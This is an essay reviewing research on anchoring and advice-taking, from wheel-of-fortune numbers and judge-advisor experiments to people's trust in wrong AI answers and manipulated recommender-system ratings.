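Suppose the wheel of fortune stops at 65 and, given enough time, you would settle on 25 percent as the African share of United Nations members. Each step of adjustment halves the remaining distance to 25, so r is 0.5, and you value the time a step takes as much as 4 percentage points of accuracy. Ignoring the randomness of the steps, the combined penalties for error and time are as follows.

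| Steps | Estimate | Error | Time cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 45 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 35 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 26.25 | 1.25 | 20 | 21.25 |

If you start from 65 and a step must remove at least 4 points of error to be worth taking, it is best to stop after three steps and answer 30, because the third step removes 5 points and a fourth would remove only 2.5. Someone who starts from 10 and also takes three steps ends at about 23. The two answers differ by 6.9 points and the anchors by 55, so the anchoring index is 0.125, or 0.5 cubed. In this model, the index is always r^t, where r is the fraction of the error left after each step and t is the number of steps. If you were in more of a hurry and a step had to remove at least 8 points to be worth taking, it would be best to stop after two steps,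 and the index would rise to 0.25.

In a companion paper, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed in two experiments that people adjust less from a starting number when time is penalized and more when errors are penalized, whether or not they came up with the number themselves. Röseler and colleagues object that the task was so unlike the usual anchoring experiments that its results may not be about anchoring.

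I think the bigger gap is that the model explains why people stop early but not why they start from a number on a wheel. In the example, someone who ignored the wheel and started from a rough guess of 35 would need only one step to reach 30. Lieder and colleagues reply that a number in an everyday question is usually relevant, so it is a reasonable place to start. This reply depends on the idea that people treat numbers as hints.

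### Facts that fit the number

Strack and Mussweiler (1997) proposed that the comparison question changes which facts come to mind, an effect they called selective accessibility. Suppose someone asks you whether the average annual temperature in Germany is above or below 20°C. To answer, you consider whether it could be 20°C, and you think of hot summer days. Those memories are still fresh when you give your own estimate, so it comes out too high. If the question mentions 5°C instead, you think of snow and your estimate comes out too low.

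A number might pull an estimate because comparing the two brings to mind thoughts that fit the number. Insufficient adjustment doesn't require such thoughts. Mussweiler and Strack reported that people who had considered a low temperature recognized words like "cold" and "snow" faster, and people who had considered a high one recognized words like "hot" and "sun" faster. In another of their experiments, people compared the length of the river Elbe with a number and then listed their thoughts about the river. Those who had seen a high number listed more thoughts that implied a long river.

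To pull an estimate, the number should also have to concern the same quantity. Strack and Mussweiler found that a figure for the height of the Brandenburg Gate shifted estimates of its height but not of its width. This counts against the idea that a number only changes how large other numbers feel, because height and width are measured in the same unit.

Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, tested a similar explanation in five experiments. They reasoned that people already think about how the thing they are judging resembles the anchor. They therefore predicted that prompting people to think about differences would weaken the anchor's influence, while prompting them to think about resemblances would have no effect.

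In the first experiment, 24 students said how much rent they would pay for apartments that varied in appearance, safety and distance from campus. Each apartment appeared beside an excellent or a terrible one, which the students had already priced at about $434 and $126 on average. Before naming a rent, some students picked the feature on which the two apartments were most alike, others picked the feature on which they differed most, and a control group picked the feature in between. The neighbouring apartment influenced rents about a quarter as much in the group that looked for differences as in the other two.

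The students had to move the mouse over a box to read it, so the researchers could measure what they looked at. The control group spent longer on an apartment's best feature when its neighbour was excellent, and longer on its worst feature when its neighbour was terrible. The group that looked for differences did the reverse.

In the second experiment, run in spring 1993, 172 students compared the chance that US troops would go to the former Yugoslavia within a year with either 30 or 70 percent, and then estimated it. The average estimates after the two numbers were 24 points apart in the control group, 17 among students who first wrote a reason that agreed with the number, and 6 among those who wrote a reason against it. In the fourth experiment, 190 students used the last two digits of their social security number as a starting probability that a Republican would win the 1996 presidential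 election. Each extra 10 points in the digits raised the estimate by about 3 points in the control group and about 1 point among students who gave a reason against the number.

If the reasons had simply pushed estimates up or down, reasons that agreed with the number should have widened the gap about as much as opposing reasons narrowed it. Agreeing reasons didn't widen the gap in any of the three experiments, which supports the idea that people already had such reasons in mind. But the samples were small, and in the first two experiments the overall test of whether the prompts mattered was not statistically significant, though more targeted comparisons were.

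The fifth experiment tested whether an anchor has more influence when people have more facts in mind for it to highlight. Students listed habits that affected either their health or their risk of becoming a crime victim. After seeing either 1,000 or 100 million, they estimated how many Americans would die of heart disease or cancer in the next ten years. The anchors had more influence on students who had listed health habits. A similar pattern for a question about crime was not significant. The result seems to conflict with evidence that knowledgeable people are harder to sway, but Chapman and Johnson argue that making a list brings more material to people's minds without making their knowledge more accurate.

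Later tests have mostly found no evidence that anchors bring to mind facts that fit them. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, tried four times to reproduce a finding from *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, an earlier study that had supported this explanation. They found no evidence for it, and a fifth experiment with a different method found none either. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, people compared something with an anchor and then named an example from the same category. The anchor did not make them more likely to name examples that fit it. In support of the explanation, Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, found that anchoring disappears when the comparison brings to mind only facts that people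 would have thought of anyway.

In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler and Strack (2000) recommend considering the opposite, much as Chapman and Johnson do. The remedy could work even if their explanation is wrong. For example, someone who took the number as a hint might also trust it less after thinking of reasons against it.

### How large a number feels

Frederick and Mochon (2012) argue that an anchor changes how people use the scale rather than what they believe about the thing they are judging, an effect they call scale distortion. After you have thought about 100 metres, 250 metres feels like a lot. If you then estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, you may picture the same tower as before but choose a lower figure, because that figure now feels large enough.

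If an anchor changes how people use a scale, it should work even when it concerns a different object on the same scale. Mochon and Frederick (2013) found that a number shifted people's estimates of a camera's price about as much when they first compared it with the price of a GPS device as when they compared it with the price of the camera. Estimating a raccoon's weight first also changed people's estimates of a giraffe's weight. Selective accessibility does not easily explain these results, because facts about raccoons are of little use in judging giraffes.

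Scale distortion should also be short-lived, because each new number on the same scale should replace the effect of the previous one. Bahník tested this with 512 people in Prague. For each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and a football field, an on-screen slot machine generated a random number from 1 to 1,000, and participants said whether the object was larger or smaller than that many metres. They estimated the sizes after making all 13 comparisons, in the same order, so 12 other questions separated each number from its estimate.

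The numbers still had a clear effect on estimates for all 13 objects. Estimates were about 234 metres higher with the highest possible number than with the lowest, an anchoring index of about 0.23. The estimate people had given just before had a much smaller effect, about 35 metres over a similar range, and it was not clear that this would hold for other objects. Scale distortion therefore can't easily explain the main result. Its defenders could reply that people settled on an estimate during the comparison and remembered it later, or that they used a separate mental scale for each object. Bahník still considers scale distortion the best explanation for effects like the one with the raccoon and the giraffe.

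This experiment is also relevant to the dispute over openly random numbers, because it found a robust effect on factual estimates in a large sample. Participants knew the range of the numbers in advance and watched the wheels spin, but they couldn't check that the machine was fair, and Bahník acknowledges that some may have doubted it.

### Taking the number as a hint

As with the redwood question, people may take a number in a question as a clue to the answer. In the simplest Bayesian version of this explanation, a person treats the number as a rough measurement of the truth and averages it with their own estimate. The weight on the number is

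weight = s² / (s² + h²)

where s is the typical error (standard deviation) of the person's own estimate and h is the typical error they expect in the hint.

Suppose you think a river is 1,000 miles long, and you expect a hint of 2,000 to be off by about 300. If your own estimate is typically off by 100, the hint should get a weight of 100²/(100² + 300²), or 0.1, and you should move to 1,100. If your estimate is typically off by 500, the weight is 500²/(500² + 300²), or about 0.74, and you should move to about 1,735. People who know less should shift more. The weight is also the anchoring index, since two people who start with the same estimate and see different numbers will end up with estimates that differ by that share of the gap between the numbers. A roll of a fair die should get a weight of 0 because it carries no information about the river's length.

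People shift more when they know less, as in the Many Labs results, and Wilson and colleagues found that people who knew a lot about the quantity were immune. Both inference and insufficient adjustment predict this pattern, so it doesn't distinguish between them. For example, if people estimate the boiling point of water on Everest by adjusting down from 212°F, someone who would accept any value from 120 to 205°F will stop at about 205, while someone with a narrower range will go further.

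The explanations differ in the role they give to people's beliefs about the number. If people are making an inference from the number, those who think it is informative should shift their estimates more, and those who think it is meaningless should not shift at all. Chapman and Johnson tested this in their third experiment. Students added 2,000 to the last four digits of their social security number and turned the result into a price between about $20 and $119. They then said whether they would sell a lottery ticket for that price and gave the lowest price they would accept. The ticket gave a 17 percent chance of $287.10 and otherwise paid $18.51, so it was worth about $64 on average.

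Selling prices rose with the digits, with a correlation of 0.45. Of the 47 students in the analysis, 34 percent said that the digits were informative about their preference. The correlation was only 0.21 among these students, compared with 0.54 among those who saw no information in the digits. The inference explanation predicts the opposite.

The comparison is weak evidence, though, because only 16 students thought the digits were informative. In a group that small, a correlation of 0.21 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.6, which includes the other group's figure. Chapman and Johnson thought the difference was probably due to chance. They also suspected that merely asking whether the digits were informative had suggested to some students that they were.

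Their fourth experiment, with four times as many people, gave the result that the inference explanation predicts. Estimates from the 28 students who thought the digits were informative about the election moved 5.4 points for every 10 points in the digits, compared with 1.8 points for the other 162 students. Both the difference between the groups and the shift among the 162 were significant. If all 190 had moved only 1.8 points, the average shift would have been a little under a quarter smaller. Inference may therefore explain part of the effect, but most of it came from students who said the digits were uninformative.

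One study suggests that people can learn to discount such hints. In a practice question, Quattrone and colleagues (1981) asked some participants whether January has more or less than 83 days. Their later estimates shifted somewhat less towards extreme anchors, perhaps because they had learned that the experimenters' numbers could be absurd.

### Pleasing the experimenter

People may also shift their estimates because they guess that the experimenter wants them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. This differs from taking the number as a hint, because a participant trying to be helpful can give a higher answer without believing it.

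Participants often suspect that the experimenter wants the number to influence them. In Chapman and Johnson's fourth experiment, 110 of the 190 students thought this about the digits they were given. Their estimates moved 2.7 points for every 10-point increase in the digits, compared with 1.5 for the other students, but the difference wasn't significant.

Other evidence suggests that demand, the wish to please the experimenter, is not the main cause. Wilson and colleagues told people to avoid being influenced by the anchor, and even told them which way it would push their answers, but the effect persisted. Participants who were trying to please the experimenter should have complied. Paying people for accurate answers should also weaken demand, yet it has usually failed to reduce the influence of supplied numbers. Demand is harder to rule out in studies without such instructions or payments,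 such as Chapman and Johnson's own.

### Whether the shift is irrational

Lieder and colleagues reduce the general case against human rationality to two premises. Being rational means following the rules of logic and probability, and people break those rules. For an anchor, the argument needs a few more steps:

1. The number carries no information about the answer.
2. The person knows this.
3. A rational person doesn't change a belief because of something they know to be uninformative.
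4. The person's belief moves towards the number.
5. So the person is being irrational.

Experimenters can make the first premise true by using a die or a wheel, and most of the dispute is about the other three.

People who think that participants take the number as a hint reject the second premise. That defence works for the redwood question, but less well when participants watch the number being drawn at random.

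Lieder and colleagues reject the third premise because it ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. Exact probabilistic reasoning about an everyday situation with hundreds of variables could take longer than a lifetime, so they count people as rational if they make the best use of limited time and mental capacity. On this view, a small remaining pull towards the starting point is acceptable in exchange for a quick answer. But this defence depends on a sensible choice of starting point, and starting from a number that you know to be random saves no obvious effort.

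Scale distortion is a reason to reject the fourth premise, because on that account the person's beliefs about the Eiffel Tower never change. Demand effects are another, because a participant who wants to please the experimenter can report a figure without believing it. The answer can still do harm in either case. Someone who offers too much for a camera because $300 has come to feel small loses money, whatever they believe about the camera.

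Selective accessibility does not weaken the argument. The facts that come to mind are a biased sample, and a careful reasoner who knew this would correct for it, as Chapman and Johnson's students partly did when prompted. The fault therefore lies in people's reasoning as well as their memory. Insufficient adjustment does not weaken the argument either, unless it is defended as a way to save time.

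In Chapman and Johnson's study, 162 students said that their social security digits were uninformative about the election, yet their estimates still rose with the digits, though by less than 2 points for every 10. This makes them among the hardest cases to explain as sound inference.

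## Advice that people know, or could learn, is worthless

Advice differs from the social security digits in Chapman and Johnson's study, or a number from a wheel, because an adviser usually knows something and it is sensible to give that some weight. People may also follow advice out of politeness. So when people move towards advice that an experimenter has called useless, it matters whether they believed the experimenter and whether they changed their judgments on purpose.

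### The judge-advisor experiment

Sniezek and Buckley introduced the standard experiment on advice, the judge-advisor system, in 1995. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, they wanted to isolate the effect of the advice itself from the give and take of a group discussion. One person, the judge, is responsible for the answer, and one or more advisers contribute to it. For each question, the procedure is:

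1. The judge gives an unaided estimate, such as the distance between two cities.
2. The judge sees an adviser's estimate.
3. The judge gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first.

The judge rarely meets the adviser. In 111 of the 129 datasets that Bailey and colleagues pooled, judges received the advice by computer, and the "adviser" is often a list of figures from a program or an earlier experiment.

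Judges commit to an estimate before they see the advice, so researchers can measure how far each person moved, not just how far apart two groups ended up. That estimate is also the judge's starting point. If people adjust too little from their starting point, as Tversky and Kahneman thought, judges should move too little towards advice, and they usually do. The average weight of advice in the pooled data was 0.39, below the 0.5 that would be right for an adviser as good as the judge. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), an experiment with 46 people, the weight stayed below 0.5 even when the adviser was more competent than the judge.

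Treffenstädt notes that researchers once attributed this underuse to people anchoring on their own estimates, but that comparisons have favoured two other explanations. One is that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's. The other is that they overrate their own opinion.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from advice that had some value. Someone who always moves a quarter of the way towards what an adviser says will underuse good advice and overuse worthless advice.

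### Advice announced as useless

In the doctoral thesis *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice", 2010), Thomas Schultze, a psychologist at Göttingen, told judges either that the advice came from competent advisers or that it consisted of random numbers from a computer and had no validity. Judges relied heavily on the supposedly competent advisers, but they didn't fully ignore the supposedly random numbers.

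*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which judges moved systematically towards advice that the researchers had described as useless. The judges were students who estimated distances and could earn rewards for accuracy. They saw one piece of advice on each question whether they wanted it or not. Bailey and colleagues list the samples and average weights as follows.

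| Experiment | Students | Average weight of advice, all conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 99 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 92 | 0.24 |

These averages pool all the conditions of each experiment, so they do not measure the weight people gave to the useless advice alone. We also cannot conclude much from how low they are, because Schultze's other experiments with distances have produced averages from 0.16 to 0.35. The first two samples were also very small.

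Judges might follow useless advice on purpose, perhaps because they doubt that it is useless, or because their own estimate was a wild guess and any other number seems as good. Schultze and colleagues therefore controlled for intentional use of the advice, and estimates still shifted towards it. Suppose one judge means to give the advice no weight but moves 10 percent of the way towards it, and another means to move 30 percent but moves 40. Each has moved 10 percentage points further than intended.

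They also found that the unintended part did not depend on the quality of the advice. In the simplest model, a judge's weight of advice is the weight they intend to give plus a constant pull. With the invented figures above, a judge gives good advice a weight of 0.4 and useless advice a weight of 0.1. The pull improves the judgment made with good advice, because it moves the weight from 0.3 to 0.4, closer to the ideal of 0.5. It worsens the judgment made with useless advice, which deserves no weight. People who habitually discount good advice might do better overall with the pull.

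### Whether the judges believed the label

Unlike people who roll a die themselves, the judges had to take the experimenter's word that the numbers were useless, and psychology students know that experimenters sometimes mislead them.

As with the mood gauge, even slight doubt that a figure is random can justify moving somewhat toward it. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the "random" figure is really another person's estimate, which would deserve a weight of 0.5. The judge should then give the figure a weight of about 0.05. If the figure also looks sensible for the two cities, the judge has more reason to doubt that it is random and to move further.

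Schultze's thesis partly supports this suspicion. It attributes the overuse of the random numbers partly to judges misperceiving how valid they were, and the rest to selective accessibility, in which the number brings to mind facts that fit it. The numbers may influence judgments even if that explanation is wrong.

Controlling for intentional use partly addresses the worry that people don't believe the advice is worthless. Judges who doubt the label and deliberately shift their judgments toward the advice count as intentional users, so their doubt can't explain the shift that remains after the control. But the control depends on people knowing their own intentions, and someone may half-believe a number without ever deciding to use it.

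The usual practice of recording negative weights as zero is another problem because, as Bailey and colleagues point out, it forces the average to be positive. If two judges change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice, and one moves 10 percent of the way towards it while the other moves 10 percent away, their true average weight is zero, but the usual rule makes it 0.05. This hardly matters for ordinary advice, with weights around 0.4, but it could create a small false effect for advice that should have none. Schultze and colleagues posted their data online, so anyone can recalculate the weights without the rule.

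### How much accuracy it costs

Schultze and colleagues describe the inability to discount useless advice as a potential threat to accuracy. How large a threat depends on the weight, and a small weight does little harm. Suppose a judge's first estimate makes the best use of what they know and is typically off by 300 km, and that a random number typically lies 500 km from that estimate. Since the number is unrelated to the judge's error, the squares of the two errors add up:

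typical final error = √(300² + (weight × 500)²)

Giving the useless number a weight of 0.1 raises the typical error from 300 to about 304 km, and a weight of 0.5 raises it to about 391 km. Not quite ignoring the number therefore adds very little error to any one estimate, far less than mistaking it for ordinary advice does.

*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments on ordinary advice. People gave less weight to advice that was very near their own estimate or very far from it, but the absolute change in their estimate still increased with that distance. An absurd figure should therefore get a low weight but still shift the answer more than a mild one.

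They also found that advice close to the first estimate made people more confident, even when they left the estimate unchanged. If the same is true of random numbers, a number that happens to land near a judge's estimate would make the judge more confident for no good reason, and the weight of advice would not measure this.

### When the flaw is there to see

Sometimes people aren't told that advice is bad but have enough information to work it out. In *Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice*, Fiedler, Hütter and colleagues (2019) asked people to estimate health risks, such as the probability that a drug user has HIV. Participants got experts' advice along with sketches of the samples the experts had based it on. Some samples were valid and others were seriously biased.

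A sample can mislead. Suppose that 1 percent of a population has HIV, and that 10 percent of people with HIV and 1 percent of people without it use drugs. Then about 9 percent of drug users have HIV. But an expert who recruits equal numbers of people with and without HIV will find that about 91 percent of the drug users in the sample have HIV. That figure mostly reflects the expert's decision about whom to recruit.

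The advice strongly affected participants' estimates whether or not the sample was valid. This held in a second experiment that made participants aware of the contrast between valid and invalid advice. Advice like this carries some information, since a skilled reader could correct for how the sample was recruited and recover the right answer. But the experiments show that showing people the evidence against a piece of advice is often not enough to make them discount it.

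### AI answers that are wrong

People who consult an AI assistant are seldom told when its answers are useless or where they came from. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how people respond when such answers are wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

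In the first experiment, people declined 36 percent of the questions when they had no AI and 6 percent when they could ask one. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers prepared in advance. People then declined 44 percent of the questions without the AI and 3 percent with it.

The next experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

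| | No AI, no stakes | AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Mean confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

Having money at stake made people consult the AI slightly less, on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4, and they got more answers right. It didn't make them noticeably more willing to decline. In an experiment with 843 people, the researchers reminded participants of the stakes before every question. Those with access to the AI declined 8 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, while those facing the same stakes without the AI declined 41 percent of the time. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the effect was about as large.

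Accuracy dropped because the researchers picked questions that the AI would get wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, answered many of the same questions correctly. The experiments can still measure how readily people give up the option of saying "I don't know".

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, people who declined to answer less often can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But participants didn't know the advice was wrong. With these stakes, it pays to answer whenever your chance of being right is above 50 percent. People with the AI reported a mean confidence of 73.5, so if we read this as a percentage, answering was the right decision given what they believed. They were right 17 percent of the time and lost about 6 cents per question. Their mistake was being so confident, and whether that was unreasonable depends on how much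 they should have trusted an AI about the colour of a turtle.

The experiments with the wheel of fortune and the random numbers in Göttingen test whether people can ignore numbers they have reason to think carry no information. These participants had no such reason to doubt the answers they received. Those answers were also plausible claims about the question, which can mislead people in a way that random numbers can't.

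### What feedback on accuracy changes

People might still learn to discount a bad adviser if they find out how often it is wrong. In an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), judges learned the right answer after each question. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022) reports that, with this feedback, they gave a poor adviser a weight of 0.26, which is half the 0.52 they gave a good one but still well above zero.

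Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran a similar test with conversations. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with the AI model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct. Over the first four conversations, the model was always right for some participants, right half the time for others, and always wrong for the rest. The fifth conversation was about a question the participant had been unsure of. The model always disagreed with the participant's answer, and it was right for about half of the participants.

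In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The researchers estimated that about 40 percent would switch to the assistant's answer on the last question by chance.

| Assistant's record | Adopted its answer on the last question | Reliability rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right 4 times out of 4 | 95% | 4.1 |
| Right 2 times out of 4 | 80% | 3.9 |
| Right 0 times out of 4 | 61% | 2.5 |

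In these experiments, the assistant that was right half the time came closest to an adviser with no information, because it did no better than guessing on questions with two possible answers. Yet four in five people adopted its answer, and they rated it almost as reliable as the assistant that had made no mistakes.

Four answers, however, are little evidence of an assistant's accuracy. Suppose you start out 80 percent sure that an assistant is right 80 percent of the time, and otherwise suspect that it is no better than a coin flip. An assistant with 80 percent accuracy would get exactly two out of four answers right about 15 percent of the time, and a coin flip would do so 37.5 percent of the time. After two mistakes in four answers, you should still be about 62 percent sure that the assistant is the more accurate kind, and expect it to be right about 69 percent of the time. If you have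 no idea of the answer yourself, it is reasonable to follow the assistant's advice.

That defence doesn't work for the assistant with four mistakes, since a good assistant would have such a record less than once in 500 times. But following its advice reduced accuracy only slightly on the last question, because most people were guessing anyway. Across all three groups, 51 percent of first answers and 47 percent of final answers were correct, while average confidence rose from 21 to 76 percent.

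The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who got no feedback, and a third compared people with and without it. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference. Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback followed helpful assistants 67 percent of the time and unhelpful ones 21 percent, while people without it followed helpful assistants 38 percent of the time and unhelpful ones 48 percent. Trust started high and fell when people saw mistakes, rather than starting low and growing with good advice. Feedback therefore worked mainly by reducing trust in bad assistants.

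Even without feedback, people had some clues that the assistant was unhelpful. They had answered two of the first four questions correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant argued against them on both. Earlier studies suggest that people can sometimes detect a bad human adviser this way, when the adviser's guesses are much worse than their own. Those advisers mostly gave bare numbers or choices, whereas this assistant gave reasons. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded people considerably more than a one-line hint with the same answer, so a fluent argument may have made the clues harder to notice.

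The persuasion also limits what we can learn from the experiments about empty advice. An argument can contain true statements about physics even when its conclusion is false, and a listener who finds it convincing is responding to its content. The participants also knew only that their adviser "may not always be correct". Their position was similar to that of most users of AI assistants, but very different from that of judges who had read that their advice was random.

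### Whether the word "algorithm" adds weight

In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) varied only the stated source of the advice. In three experiments with 1,500 people in total, participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice, and revised their estimates. The advice supposedly came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people.

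In the first experiment, where the advice was always the true count, the weight of advice was about 0.11 higher for the algorithm on easy photographs, and the gap was 0.04 wider on hard ones. People who saw algorithmic advice also became more confident in their own first guesses as the experiment went on, and spent less time on them.

In the second experiment, each of 514 people saw both labels. The overall gap shrank to 0.07, and nearly all of it came from the hard photographs. People who see both labels can compare them directly, so they may have noticed that the two sources were equally good.

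In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true count. People gave this advice less weight, marking the algorithm down by over 14 points and the crowd by 11. The larger drop for the algorithm fits the common observation that people quickly lose faith in a machine after seeing it make a mistake. The results also show that people could partly tell good advice from bad without being told the answers, perhaps because a doubled count often looks wrong.

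Other studies have found that the label has the opposite effect. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020) describes growing evidence that people adjust less towards advice when it is described as statistical than when it is described as human. Bogert and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which difficulty made no difference, or in which people relied less on algorithms as the task got harder. The type of task probably matters, because people expect a computer to be good at counting heads in a photograph, while a forecast may seem to need judgment. It probably also matters whether the algorithm is compared with 5,000 strangers or with one named expert.

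More recent evidence from Jones and colleagues is consistent with Bogert's. In their fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent of the time. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the AI and the humans wrote their own arguments and the AI may have argued better.

All the advice in the experiments by Bogert and colleagues depended on the true count, including the figures that were double the true count. Someone who spotted the pattern could have halved those figures and got the exact answer. The experiments therefore don't show whether people find a random number harder to ignore when it supposedly comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a crowd. Testing that would require a version of the experiment with random advice.

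## Random recommendations and altered ratings

Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that suggests films, songs and products, have run experiments in which the recommendations are random or contain a deliberate error. Many of these systems show a person a prediction of how they will rate a film, such as 4.5 stars out of 5. The person then watches and rates the film, and the system uses that rating to make its next predictions. An adviser may know the distance between two cities better than you do, but not how much you enjoyed a film, so even an accurate prediction should have little effect on the rating you give right after watching it.

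In an early test, *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked people to re-rate films. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their old ratings. Others saw a "prediction" set one star above or below their old rating, and they tended to move towards it. People could detect systems that manipulated predictions, but they rated towards the number whether or not it was accurate. They had seen the films before the study, so they may have used the number to fill gaps in their memory.

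### An invented score for a comedy

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments in which people rated something new immediately after seeing it, so they didn't have to rely on memory. An earlier version, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), gives the details. In the first experiment, 206 people rated television shows they knew, which made it believable that a system could predict their tastes. They then watched an episode of a little-known situation comedy, about 24 minutes long, and rated it from 1 to 5 stars in half-star steps.

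Most participants also saw a "system rating" of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, which they read was the system's prediction of their own rating. The researchers had assigned these numbers at random, so they carried no information about how much anyone would like the episode. Some participants saw the number before the episode and some afterwards. Others saw it beforehand with a warning that the system was "in its early stages of development" and its prediction tentative. The 29 people who saw no number gave the episode 3.22 stars on average.

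| When people saw the number, and how the researchers described the system | Average rating after 4.5 | Average rating after 1.5 | Anchoring index (from means) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode, no warning | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.23 |
| After the episode, no warning | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.18 |
| Before the episode, system in development | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.08 |

A prediction shown before an episode could work like a placebo, by making the episode funnier or duller to watch. A prediction shown afterwards can't change what the episode was like, yet it shifted ratings by nearly as much, and the difference between the two effects was well within chance. The prediction therefore probably affects people when they turn their reaction into stars.

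People who read the warning saw the same 1.5 or 4.5, on the same scale and at the same point, as people who didn't. If the number affected ratings only by being fresh in their minds, or by changing how large 3 stars felt, the warning should have made no difference. If they took the number as a hint, they should have given it less weight when the system sounded unreliable. With the warning, the gap between the high and low groups fell from 0.70 to 0.25 stars, and the smaller gap was not statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that anchoring on recommendations is "not a purely numerical or priming-based effect".

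The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. A significant gap in one group and a non-significant gap in another don't establish that the two gaps differ. The difference, calculated from the averages and spreads in the 2011 version, is 0.45 stars, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.1. That version also reports the smaller effect as 0.16 standard deviations, although its averages and spreads imply about 0.27. A demand effect could also produce the same pattern, since people who want to please the experimenter have less reason to agree with a system the experimenter calls unfinished.

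### Adding a known error

Real systems' predictions are partly right, so when someone's rating matches one, the prediction may have reflected their taste or influenced their rating. To separate these two effects, Adomavicius and colleagues added a known error to genuine predictions.

In the second experiment, 197 new participants rated shows they knew, and an algorithm used those ratings, along with the ones from the first experiment, to predict how they would rate shows they had not seen. It then picked a show with a prediction between 2.5 and 3.5 stars, which left room on the scale to raise or lower the prediction. Participants were randomly assigned to see the true prediction, the prediction with 1.5 stars added, the prediction with 1.5 stars subtracted, or, in the control group, no prediction. Because assignment was random, the alteration carried no information about a person's taste,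 although the original prediction did.

The researchers measured rating drift, the person's rating minus the system's original prediction. Drift averaged 0.40 stars when they had raised the prediction shown, −0.12 when they had lowered it, 0.13 when they had left it unchanged, and 0.14 in the control group. A 3-star difference in the prediction shown therefore produced a 0.52-star difference in ratings, an anchoring index of about 0.17. The difference between the raised and lowered groups was clearly significant, but neither group differed more than marginally from people who saw the true prediction.

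It is also unclear whether high or low numbers influence ratings more. In the first experiment, the low number significantly reduced ratings compared with the control group, but the high number did not significantly raise them. In the second experiment, the effects were similar in both directions overall, but among the half of participants who happened to watch the same comedy, only the raised prediction had a significant effect.

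The third experiment tested how the shift grows with the size of the error. After rating 50 jokes, 61 people read 40 more with a predicted rating beside each one. The researchers left ten predictions unchanged and altered the other 30 by up to 1.5 stars.

| Stars added to the prediction | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating drift | −0.53 | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

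Ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for each star of alteration, and the researchers found no significant departure from a straight line. But the alterations covered a narrow range, and the response may level off for larger errors, as it did in Yasseri and Reher's game. A prediction 3 stars away from someone's reaction might seem absurd to them. The correlation between alteration and drift averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 between people, although some of that spread must be noise in ratings of a few dozen jokes.

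### Songs, averages and lists

The same group has repeated the experiment in several forms. In their 2022 review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues report that ratings of films, television shows, songs and jokes shifted by about 0.35 stars for each star added to or taken from the displayed prediction. They use "preference pollution" to mean the influence of a displayed prediction on the rating someone gives after trying the item.

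In one of these experiments, people could buy songs by naming their own price. Each extra star in the displayed rating raised the price they would pay by almost 20 percent, even after they had listened to a sample. The buyers can't have been copying a number on the same scale, because the ratings were in stars and the prices in cents. By contrast, die rolls did not change asking prices for wine in Amsterdam. The wine sellers had rolled the number themselves, whereas the song buyers had reason to think that the rating reflected their taste.

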